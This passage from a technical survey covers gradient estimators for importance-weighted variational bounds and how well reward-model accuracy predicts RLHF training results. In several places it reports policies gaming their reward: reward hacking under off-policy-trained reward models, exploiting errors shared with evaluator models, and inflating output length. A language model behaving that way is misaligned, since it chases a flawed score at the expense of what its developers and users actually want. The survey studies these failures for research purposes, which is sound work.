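Their estimator builds on an observation about the ELBO, the case $K=1$. The parameters $\phi$ affect $\log w$ in two ways. They determine where the sample $z$ lands, and they also appear in the density $q_\phi(z|x)$ in the denominator of $w$. The chain rule separates the two effects:

$$\nabla_\phi\log w=\underbrace{\frac{\partial\log w}{\partial z}\frac{\partial z}{\partial\phi}}_{\text{path term}}-\underbrace{\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(z|x)}_{\text{score term, with }z\text{ held fixed}} .$$

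The score term averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline leaves a score-function gradient unbiased. Roeder, Wu and Duvenaud (2017), in *Sticking the Landing*, therefore proposed dropping it, which only requires the code to treat $\phi$ as a constant inside $\log q_\phi$. If the proposal matches the posterior exactly, $w$ is the same for every $z$, so the path term is zero for every sample. The ordinary estimate still contains the score term, whose noise keeps moving the parameters away from the optimum.

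In the earlier example of two shifted Gaussians, the path term is $-\phi$ and the score term is $\epsilon$. The ordinary estimate, $-\phi-\epsilon$, has a standard deviation of 1. Without the score term, the estimate is $-\phi$ and has no noise.

This result is unusually favourable because the log-weight of two Gaussians with the same variance is linear in $z$. In the 20-dimensional test model, where the variances differ, dropping the score term divides the noise in the gradient for $b$ by four. Roeder and colleagues noted that dropping it can also increase the noise, because the score term sometimes cancels part of the path term's noise. For the mean of a Gaussian proposal, dropping it increases the noise when the proposal's variance is less than half the posterior's.

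### Squared weights

With more than one sample, the gradient of the log-average is $\sum_k v_k\nabla_\phi\log w_k$, where $v_k=w_k/\sum_j w_j$ is a normalised weight. Each score term is now multiplied by $v_k$, which depends on the same $z_k$, so the product no longer averages to zero. Roeder and colleagues dropped the score terms anyway. Training improved, so they conjectured that the resulting estimator was unbiased, but they could not prove it.

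Tucker and colleagues showed that the conjecture is false. The shifted Gaussians are a simple counterexample. Every path term is $-\phi$ and the normalised weights add up to 1, so with $\phi=0.5$ the truncated estimate is −0.5 for every $K$. This equals the gradient of the ELBO, whereas the gradient of the importance-weighted bound is about $-0.64/K$.

Instead of dropping the score terms, Tucker and colleagues worked out their average. With the other samples held fixed, the average of $v_k\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(z_k|x)$ is a score-function gradient in which $v_k$ plays the part of the reward. Since $v_k$ is a smooth function of $z_k$, a reparameterised gradient has the same average:

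$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_k\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(z_k|x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\left[(v_k-v_k^2)\,\frac{\partial\log w_k}{\partial z_k}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial\phi}\right].$$

Subtracting this from $v_k$ times the path term leaves only the square:

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_K=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k^2\,\frac{\partial\log w_k}{\partial z_k}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial\phi}\right].$$

The quantity inside the expectation is the doubly-reparameterised estimator. It is unbiased and costs no more to compute than the ordinary one.

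For large $K$, each $v_k$ is close to $w_k/(KZ)$, so the estimate is roughly $1/K$ times an average of $K$ independent terms. That average converges to a generally nonzero value, with a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt K$. The estimate therefore has a mean proportional to $1/K$ and a standard deviation proportional to $K^{-3/2}$, so its SNR grows as $\sqrt K$. It lacks the noisy linear term of the ordinary estimate. Tucker and colleagues gave only an informal argument for this rate, which Daudel and Roueff later proved.

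For the shifted Gaussians, the estimate becomes $-\phi\sum_k v_k^2$, which has the right sign for every possible draw. At $K=100$ its SNR is near 20, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary estimate. This comparison makes the bound look slightly better than it is, because the same technique applied to the ELBO ($K=1$) gives an estimate with no noise. The SNR therefore falls from infinity at $K=1$ to a finite value at $K=2$, and grows with $K$ after that.

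Tucker and colleagues also repeated the 20-dimensional test, and the SNR of the new estimator rose with $K$. They then trained models with $K=64$ on MNIST, on Omniglot (a dataset of handwritten characters) and on filling in the bottom half of a digit from the top half. In all three cases the new estimator had lower variance and gave better test results than the ordinary estimator of the same bound. Each method was run only three times, but comparing estimators of the same bound is the right way to tell whether the bound or the estimator is at fault.

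The remedy also helps with a related bound. *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (Sobolev and Vetrov, 2019) studies inference networks with their own hidden variables, so even $q_\phi(z|x)$ must be estimated from several samples. Using more samples tightened the bound but lowered the SNR, and a second reparameterisation reduced this drop.

### The same fault without reparameterisation

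When the hidden variables are discrete, the score-function gradient has to take over, as it does for language models. For the importance-weighted bound it is

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_K=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\log\hat Z-v_k\big)h_k\right],\qquad h_k=\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(z_k|x).$$

In the score-function gradient estimator, $\log\hat Z$ acts as a reward that all $K$ samples share, whether or not they contributed to it. In *Control Variate Design for Score-Function Gradient Estimators in Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, Daudel, Tran and Zhang (2026) proved that the variance of this estimator generally grows in proportion to $K$.

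Mnih and Rezende addressed the problem in 2016 with VIMCO (variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives). VIMCO gives each sample $z_k$ its own baseline, which is the value $\log\hat Z$ would have if the arithmetic or geometric mean of the other weights replaced $w_k$. Subtracting the baseline leaves roughly the sample's own contribution, and the estimate stays unbiased because the baseline doesn't depend on $z_k$.

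VIMCO stops the variance from growing, but Daudel, Tran and Zhang proved that its SNR still falls as $1/\sqrt K$ in both versions. In the arithmetic version, sample $k$'s own contribution to $\log\hat Z$ is approximately $v_k-1/K$ for large $K$. The formula then subtracts $v_k$, which leaves a coefficient of about $-1/K$ on every $h_k$. The resulting sum, $-\frac1K\sum_k h_k$, has mean zero and a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt K$. The signal shrinks faster, as $1/K$, so the ratio of signal to noise falls as $1/\sqrt K$.

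The repair is tiny. Liévin, Dittadi and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Variance Control of the Score Function Gradient Estimator for Importance Weighted Bounds*, added the constant $\log(1-1/K)$ to the arithmetic baseline, which amounts to replacing $w_k$ by zero rather than by a mean. The coefficient of $h_k$ becomes

$$-\log(1-v_k)-v_k\approx\frac{v_k^2}{2},$$

so the squared normalised weights appear again, and the SNR again grows as $\sqrt K$. This estimator is one of a family that they named OVIS, for optimal variance importance sampling. Their derivation of the rate was heuristic. Daudel, Tran and Zhang proved it, and also showed that zero is the best fixed number to put in place of $w_k$ when $K$ is large.

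The table lists values from the large-$K$ formulas for the shifted Gaussians at $\phi=0.5$ and $K=100$. All four estimators have the same mean, −0.0064, because they estimate the gradient of the same bound.

| Estimator | Standard deviation | SNR | As $K$ grows, SNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reparameterised | 0.127 | 0.05 | falls as $1/\sqrt K$ |
| VIMCO, arithmetic mean | 0.1 | 0.06 | falls as $1/\sqrt K$ |
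| OVIS, zero in place of $w_k$ | 0.0018 | 3.6 | grows as $\sqrt K$ |
| Doubly reparameterised | 0.00033 | 19.6 | grows as $\sqrt K$ |

At $K=100$, the VIMCO and OVIS baselines differ by a constant of about −0.01, and this difference changes the SNR by a factor of more than 50. Since such a small change to the baseline removes the problem, the bound is unlikely to be the cause.

Liévin and colleagues saw the effect in training too. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussian clusters, where the hidden variable is the cluster each data point came from, and ran each method with five random seeds. The inference networks trained with their estimators became more accurate as $K$ grew, but those trained with VIMCO did not benefit from the extra samples.

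### Loosening the bound on purpose

Another way out is to change the objective so that its gradient never vanishes. Daudel and colleagues proposed the VR-IWAE bound, named after the variational Rényi (VR) bound and the IWAE, which raises each weight to a power before averaging:

$$\mathcal{L}_K^{(\alpha)}=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k^{\,1-\alpha}\right],\qquad 0\le\alpha<1 .$$

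At $\alpha=0$ this is the importance-weighted bound, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the ELBO. Values in between make the weights more equal, so at $\alpha=0.5$ a weight 100 times as large as another counts only 10 times as much.

For any $\alpha$ above zero, the bound stays below $\log Z$ even with infinitely many samples, unless the proposal matches the posterior. The remaining gap depends on $\phi$, so training the inference network can still reduce it. Daudel and colleagues proved that the SNR of the ordinary reparameterised gradient then grows as $\sqrt{MK}$ for both networks. For the shifted Gaussians with $\alpha=0.5$, the expected gradient tends to −0.25 rather than zero, and the SNR at $K=100$ is about 2.4 with the same estimator. The drawback is that a gap of 0.0625 remains however many samples are used, compared with 0.125 for the ELBO.

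Daudel and Roueff worked out the constants in these rates as well as the powers of $K$. A larger $\alpha$ generally lowers the noise but moves the target further from the log-probability, so they describe choosing $\alpha$ as a trade-off between bias and variance. The choice of estimator still matters at a fixed $\alpha$. When the proposal matches the posterior, the leading noise term of the doubly-reparameterised gradient is zero, while the ordinary gradient still has noise from the score term. In the linear Gaussian test model with large $K$, the SNR of the doubly-reparameterised gradient for $b$ is $4/\alpha$ times that of the ordinary gradient, or eight times at $\alpha=0.5$.

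The theory does not determine which value of $\alpha$ to use, and experiments show why a single value would be hard to recommend. Daudel, Tran and Zhang trained a sigmoid belief network, a generative model with layers of binary hidden variables, on MNIST with $K=50$. At the start, the estimated log-probability rose much faster with larger values of $\alpha$. Later, the runs with $\alpha=0.5$ and $0.7$ overtook the run with $\alpha=0.9$, whose bound was looser.

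### When a few weights dominate

All the $\sqrt K$ rates assume that the average over samples is close to its expected value. This assumption fails when one or two weights are much larger than the rest, which is called weight degeneracy. Degeneracy is likely in high dimensions, because log-weights are often sums of many small contributions, one per dimension, and exponentiating them magnifies their spread.

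Estimators built on squared weights need especially many samples, because squaring exaggerates the differences between weights. For the shifted Gaussians in 20 dimensions, with a shift of 0.5 in each, the variance of $w/Z$ is about 150, so an average of weights is fairly stable with a few thousand samples. For squared weights, the variance relative to the squared mean is about 500 million. The ordinary estimator therefore starts to fail at a much smaller number of samples than the number needed to guarantee that the better estimator's SNR grows.

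In between, the better estimator still always points the right way in this example, because it is $-\phi$ times a positive number. If a single weight dominates completely, the estimate becomes the path term of one sample. Daudel and Roueff conjecture that under severe mismatch the doubly-reparameterised estimator, like the ordinary one, generally reverts to its behaviour at $K=1$, and their simulations support this. They therefore recommend using $K=1$ early in training, using the saved computation for more steps, and raising $K$ once the proposal has improved. The effective sample size can help determine when to switch.

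Real models can stay in the degenerate regime for a long time. When Liévin and colleagues trained a sigmoid belief network on MNIST with up to 50 samples, the effective sample size was only between 1.0 and 3.5. The OVIS estimator described above, which assumes a large effective sample size, barely improved on VIMCO there. A biased variant designed for one dominant weight did significantly better with 10 or more samples. This variant leaves out the $-\sum_k v_kh_k$ part of the gradient, much as Roeder and colleagues had done. Daudel, Tran and Zhang used up to 8,192 samples on a trained network of this type and still did not see the predicted advantage of OVIS over VIMCO.

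Raising $\alpha$ is the more practical remedy for degeneracy, but it loosens the bound. In 100 dimensions, again with a shift of 0.5 in each, the relative variance of the weights falls from about $7\times10^{10}$ at $\alpha=0$ to about 500 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.3 at $\alpha=0.9$. The gap that remains with infinitely many samples is 6.25 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 11.25 at $\alpha=0.9$, compared with 12.5 for the ELBO, so most of the advantage over the ELBO is lost by the time the variance is low.

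### How much of the 2018 finding survives

Rainforth and colleagues' theorem is correct for the estimator they analysed, which was in common use. It does not hold for every unbiased estimator of the same gradient, so the collapse in SNR is mostly due to the estimator.

The expected gradient shrinks because of the bound, so no unbiased estimator can avoid it. A better estimator reduces the noise, leaving a gradient that is merely too small, which a larger step size can in principle correct. Optimisers such as Adam partly do this automatically. Even so, Daudel, Tran and Zhang found that more samples did not always help. They started a Gaussian proposal five units from its target and trained it using Adam with a fixed learning rate. As the proposal neared the target, VIMCO stalled first, then OVIS. New estimators whose noise vanishes at the optimum kept improving, but they ended closer to the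 target with $K=10$ than with $K=100$.

There is also some evidence that the bound's own gradient is not always the best signal for the inference network. On MNIST, Tucker and colleagues got their best results from two biased methods: the truncated estimator of Roeder and colleagues, and a doubly-reparameterised form of reweighted wake-sleep, which trains the inference network to reduce the KL divergence from the posterior to the proposal. These methods in effect give the inference network its own objective, as PIWAE does. On completing half-digits, however, the truncated estimator and reweighted wake-sleep did worse than the unbiased gradient, and reweighted wake-sleep became unstable late in training. The 2018 suggestion to give the two networks separate objectives therefore remains reasonable, but it doesn't help on every task.

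In small problems, a tight bound with a good estimator can be clearly better than the ELBO. Daudel, Tran and Zhang fitted a model of exchange-rate volatility with three unknown parameters, using a likelihood estimate that they could not differentiate. They gradually lowered $\alpha$ to zero, so that training ended on the importance-weighted bound. The proposal trained with the ELBO badly understated the uncertainty in the parameters. When they used each proposal for importance sampling, the effective sample size as a share of the number of draws was 49.6% for the proposal trained with the tighter bound and 5% for the one trained with the ELBO.

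## What reward-model accuracy measures and how well it predicts training results

The tightness of a variational bound is the size of a gap. The usual measure for reward models, accuracy, is a count of correct rankings, so it leaves out how large the errors are. For a prompt $x$, Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of a reward model $r$ as

$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=P_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

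where $r_G$ is the ground truth reward and $\mathcal D$ is a distribution over pairs of outputs. The accuracy over a set of prompts is the average over those prompts. Random guessing scores 50%.

### Order and the choice of pairs

Accuracy depends only on the signs of the reward differences, so a reward model that gives three answers the rewards 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has the same accuracy as one that gives them −0.9, 0 and 0.9.

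Accuracy also depends on $\mathcal D$, sometimes heavily. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A to D in order from best to worst, and the reward model makes a single mistake, ranking B above A. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 83% if all pairs are equally likely. But suppose the policy produces A and B 45% of the time each, and C and D 5% of the time each. If we sample pairs of different answers from the policy, about 69% of them consist of A and B, so the reward model's accuracy over all the sampled pairs is only about 31%.

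A reward model's accuracy is on-policy when measured on outputs sampled from the policy being trained, and off-policy when measured on outputs from elsewhere, usually from other language models, as in public benchmarks. The two measures can rank reward models in opposite orders. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models to guide Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and varied how many of the training pairs came from that model. The reward model trained only on Pythia's outputs had an on-policy accuracy of 66.0% and an off-policy accuracy of 63.0%. The one trained only on other models' outputs scored 58.7% on-policy and 76.2% off-policy. A benchmark would rank the second higher, but in their experiments training with reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

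### Experiments with a simulated ground truth

Human judgements are expensive, so many experiments use another reward model as the ground truth. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this and found that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best language models on all three tasks they tested. Of the results in this area, this one sounds like the strongest evidence against preferring more accurate reward models. They trained the reward models to assess long answers to factual questions, with accuracies ranging from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

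Three other reward models scored the policies in this experiment. Their accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than those of the most accurate reward models being tested, so a policy could score well by exploiting errors that both sets of models shared. Chen and colleagues also found their best results by searching over many combinations of accuracy and training length, and gave no correlation coefficient. If the results are noisy, the best one will often fall in the middle of the range simply because most of the combinations do. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models overfit, but their experiment does not isolate that cause.

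Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more systematic comparison. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, after flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the ground truth while the other nine served as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings. The team measured success as

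$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{copy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{truth}})-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average ground truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, and the other two policies result from optimising the copy and the ground truth. A value of 1 means that optimising the copy worked as well as optimising the ground truth itself.

The team measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. For PPO without a KL penalty, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and success was 0.64. Accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation in success, and policies trained on equally accurate reward models could perform very differently. For best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest reward, the correlation was 0.75. The 90 pairings share ten reward models and ten policies,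 so they provide weaker evidence than 90 independent pairings would.

How one measures accuracy changes these figures. The following are Spearman correlations, which compare only rankings, and for PPO the starting value was 0.61.

- Changing which language model wrote the test responses moved the correlation for PPO between 0.53 and 0.65. Responses from the policy's own initial model gave the highest value for PPO but the lowest for best-of-N.
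- Accuracy on mathematical prompts predicted mathematical results well for best-of-N (0.61) but hardly at all for PPO (0.15).
- Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67.
- In a separate comparison of KL penalties, the correlation was 0.48 at $\lambda=0$, 0.67 at $\lambda=0.05$ and 0.63 at $\lambda=0.1$.

The first value in the last comparison should have been close to 0.61, since the reward models and the penalty were the same. Differences of 0.1 between such coefficients may therefore mean little. Response quality showed a clearer pattern. The most informative test pairs for PPO contained a highly ranked response and a middling one, while those for best-of-N contained a middling response and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to rank good outputs correctly.

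### Human votes and task scores

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge language models trained using different reward models. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts and scored them with nine leading reward models. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring response to each prompt with another at a randomly chosen rank, then trained a copy of Llama on the pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preferred and rejected responses without sampling new ones during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes.

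Accuracy on human preference data was the best predictor of the votes, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, but the team had picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the range of scores was narrow. The choice of reward model mattered, as the trained models' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement over the original Llama, which scored 1178.

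*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, lists the accuracy of only nine reward models on hard prompts, which correlates with the Arena scores at 0.71. That correlation depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which have the same developer and came top on both measures. Without them, it falls to 0.28.

The experiment also provides little evidence about policy gradients. The reward models influenced training only through their ranking of the 16 responses, so the distances between rewards could not matter. This setting favours accuracy as a predictor, and Frick and colleagues caution that online methods such as PPO may require different properties in a reward model.

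*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N with PPO, using scores on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and in most of its categories a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. For best-of-16, the correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87 across 113 reward models. PPO takes much more compute, so the paper tested only 17 reward models with it. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

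| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but spoiled with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

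Over all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the result of PPO is 0.72, because of the failures at the bottom of the scale. Without the three spoiled reward models it is −0.72, because some high-scoring reward models did not suit this policy. Among the nine in the first row it is −0.26, which reflects differences of about one point among policies that all did well. Even the sign of the correlation therefore depends on which reward models are included. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for strong training results.

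Later studies also found that accuracy only loosely predicts training results. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with two such reward models, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. Across a wider set of reward models, accuracies were often so close that they hardly separated strong models from weak ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models capture individual users' preferences. The Spearman correlation between benchmark rankings and results ranged, depending on the benchmark, from 0.03 to 0.37 for PPO and from 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-N.

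Most of these correlations are positive, and the negative ones come from narrow or mismatched sets of reward models. Razin and colleagues also found negative correlations, −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. But to isolate the effect of low reward variance, they built one of their six reward models to be perfectly accurate while barely separating the outputs. They stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training. In their experiments, policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given ground truth reward with less divergence from the initial policy. Accuracy is a weak and unstable predictor of training results. It is useful for ruling out very bad reward models, but there is no general rule that higher accuracy harms training.

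### Outputs that the benchmark did not cover

Two explanations for the loose connection do not involve weak gradients. One is that reward models score different outputs in training from those in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank the outputs of their own base model, or of closely related models, higher than other reward models do. This may partly explain why those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct suited the Tulu policy so poorly.

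It cannot be the whole reason. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, also had the best result of all 17 in best-of-16 sampling, where every candidate came from the initial Tulu policy, so it evidently ranked those outputs well. Yet PPO with the same reward model ended at 54.5, barely above the starting score. Either the reward model's rankings got worse as training moved the policy towards new outputs, or something other than ranking went wrong.

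Telling these apart requires tracking a reward model's quality during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this on questions with known answers, so it needs no simulated ground truth. The team calibrated two rewards on answers from four other language models, froze them, and used them to train Qwen3-1.7B. They then checked all 25,600 answers sampled in each run against the answer key. The team's new reward tracked the policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as the other, and the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat throughout training. The new reward also ranked answers to the same question better. These advantages only partly carried over to the policy, because neither reward gave it much usable signal in most updates, not because its outputs changed during training.

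### Selection favours errors

The other explanation is over-optimisation. Some outputs get high rewards because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, so selecting for high reward also selects for the reward model's errors. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it.

Wen and colleagues worked out the simplest case. Suppose the reward is the ground truth plus independent noise, $r=r_G+z$, and both parts are Gaussian with mean zero and variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$. Among outputs with reward $c$, the average ground truth reward is then

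$$\mathbb{E}[r_G\mid r=c]=d\,c,\qquad d=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_z^2}.$$

Only the fraction $d$ of a high reward is real. The same fraction determines the accuracy. For two random outputs, the difference in reward and the difference in ground truth are Gaussian with correlation $\sqrt d$, and two such variables have the same sign with probability

$$\mathrm{acc}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt d}{\pi}.$$

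(Wen and colleagues left this as an integral and solved it numerically.) The table applies the formula to best-of-16 sampling. Its last column shows the average ground truth reward of the chosen output, in standard deviations above that of a random output.

| Accuracy | Real share of the reward, $d$ | Gain from best-of-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10% | 0.55 |
| 70% | 35% | 1.04 |
| 80% | 65% | 1.43 |
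| 90% | 90% | 1.68 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.77 |

At 70% accuracy, nearly two-thirds of the winning output's apparent advantage is noise. But higher accuracy always helps in this model, and choosing from more outputs never lowers the average ground truth reward. If real reward models behaved this way, accuracy would perfectly predict the result of best-of-N.

When Wen and colleagues used one of their reward models as the ground truth, the ground truth reward hardly fell as they selected more strongly using imperfect copies of that model. When they used another model as the ground truth, the reward fell noticeably for nearly all the copies, although the accuracies were similar. Independent Gaussian noise cannot produce such a fall, so the copies' errors must have had some other structure.

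A few large errors can make an accurate reward model a poor guide for optimisation. A reward model that ranks everything correctly, except that it gives the highest rewards to the worst 1% of outputs, is still about 98% accurate, because only about 2% of random pairs include exactly one of these outputs. Best-of-N with this model returns one of the worst outputs 15% of the time with 16 candidates, 63% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,280, the number Wen and colleagues used. Training a policy on this reward can do similar damage once the policy finds these outputs.

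Rewarding length is a common mistake of this kind. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making outputs longer, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept lengths much more stable. The team found that such weaknesses mattered more for chat quality than differences in RewardBench scores. Lai and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in the reasoning of their two generative reward models. On one benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse gave unsound reasons, such as a preference for bullet points, for 59% of its correct choices, against 40% for the other. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the reasons, and comparing only two reward models cannot establish what caused the collapse. Still, a reward model that prefers the right answer because of its bullet points will also give high rewards to bad answers with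 bullet points.

Frick and colleagues found a further hint that isolated weaknesses matter. The correlation with human votes peaked at 0.80 when they gave more weight to the prompt categories in which a reward model was least accurate. Accuracy counts all ranking errors equally, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to fix by accounting for the harm each error does.

### Where perfect accuracy is enough

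Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one for best-of-N sampling. A perfectly accurate reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly, so best-of-N always selects whichever of the N candidates has the highest ground truth reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so they can be arbitrarily close together.

When accuracy is below 100%, it matters which pairs the reward model ranks wrongly. In the example with answers A to D, the reward model that ranked B above A had an accuracy of 83%, and it returns B instead of the better answer A whenever both are among the candidates. A reward model that confuses only C and D has the same accuracy when all pairs are equally likely, but it returns the best candidate whenever A or B is present.

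Policy-gradient training has no such guarantee, even when the reward model is 100% accurate. Shrinking all the differences between rewards towards zero leaves their order and the accuracy unchanged, but it also shrinks the expected gradient of the reward.

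## Reward variance and flat objectives

To measure how far apart a reward model places the policy's outputs, Razin and colleagues use the reward variance. For a single prompt and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)^2\big],\qquad V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)],$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled outputs. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same reward to everything the policy is likely to produce.

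Multiplying every reward by 0.01 divides the variance by 10,000 without affecting accuracy. Variance can also be low when the rewards span a wide range. A reward model might score fluent text far above gibberish but give all fluent answers nearly the same reward. Even if it ranked every answer correctly, its reward variance would be tiny for a policy that writes only fluent text. The variance depends on the policy's probabilities as well as the rewards, so it differs between policies and changes during training.

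### The gradient of a softmax policy

The link between variance and gradient is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has one adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}} .$$

Raising $\theta_y$ raises $\pi(y)$ at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers every other $\pi(z)$ at the rate $\pi(z)\pi(y)$. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

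$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).$$

An output's logit therefore rises if its reward is above average, and it rises faster if the policy already produces that output often. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to $\mathbb{E}|r(y)-V|$, the average distance of the reward from its mean. This is never more than the standard deviation, so the gradient's norm is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\pi[r]}$. The KL penalty doesn't change this at the start of training, when the policy and the reference policy are the same.

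A language model has no separate logit for each output, because the same parameters influence all of them. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that its gradient vanishes too. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\lVert\nabla V\rVert\le 6LJ\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi[r]^{1/3},$$

where $L$ is the output length in tokens and $J$ is the greatest sensitivity of the next-token logits to the parameters. The proof splits the outputs according to whether their reward is more than some distance $c$ from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant ones have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}_\pi[r]/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJ\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi[r]/c^2$ to the gradient. The others contribute at most $2LJc$. Setting $c=\mathrm{Var}_\pi[r]^{1/3}$ gives the result. The expected reward does not appear in the bound,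 so a policy whose likely outputs are all equally bad gets as little gradient as one whose outputs are all perfect.

A shorter argument gives a stronger bound. The policy gradient is the average of $(r(y)-V)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its length is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. The second factor is at most $2LJ$, so the bound falls with the square root of the variance, as it does for a tabular policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses this argument to justify a training loss that increases the variance of a learned cost function.

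But raising an upper bound on the gradient does not guarantee a larger gradient. Suppose a tabular policy has $n$ equally likely outputs, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0. The variance is 0.25 for every $n$, while the expected reward rises at a rate of $0.25/n$, because each output has to be learned separately. *MMR1* (2025), which chooses training prompts partly by their reward variance, proves a lower bound on the expected improvement from a REINFORCE step. The bound is proportional to the variance, with constants that depend on the policy. No such bound can hold for every policy, since the gradient is a covariance between the reward and the score function, and a covariance can be zero even when both quantities vary.

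### An example with three outputs

Suppose a policy produces three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their ground truth rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Reward model A ranks every pair correctly but gives all three outputs nearly the same reward. Reward model B wrongly ranks the first output above the second, but scores the third well above both. Since the policy produces the first two outputs most often, B correctly ranks only 31% of sampled pairs of different outputs.

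| | Rewards | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Gradient for each logit | Initial rate of increase in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.11 | −0.15, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.0338 |
| A | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.000044 | −0.003, 0.0016, 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.1, 0, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.083 | −0.025, −0.06, 0.085 | 0.0049 |

The last column is the inner product of the ground truth's gradient with the gradient that training follows, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A's gradient points in exactly the right direction but is one-fiftieth as long as the ground truth's. B's gradient is 29 times as long as A's, but its cosine with the true gradient is only 0.25, mainly because it pushes down the second output, which should be rising at this stage. As a result, the true reward initially rises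 about seven times faster under B than under A.

Learning is about seven times faster with the ground truth reward than with B, so B's mistake isn't helping. B beats A only because A's rewards are so close together. A step size 50 times larger would make A equivalent to the ground truth in this example, though in real training such small differences can get lost in noise. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that some reward errors do speed up learning, by steering the policy away from mediocre outputs.

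### A minimum training time

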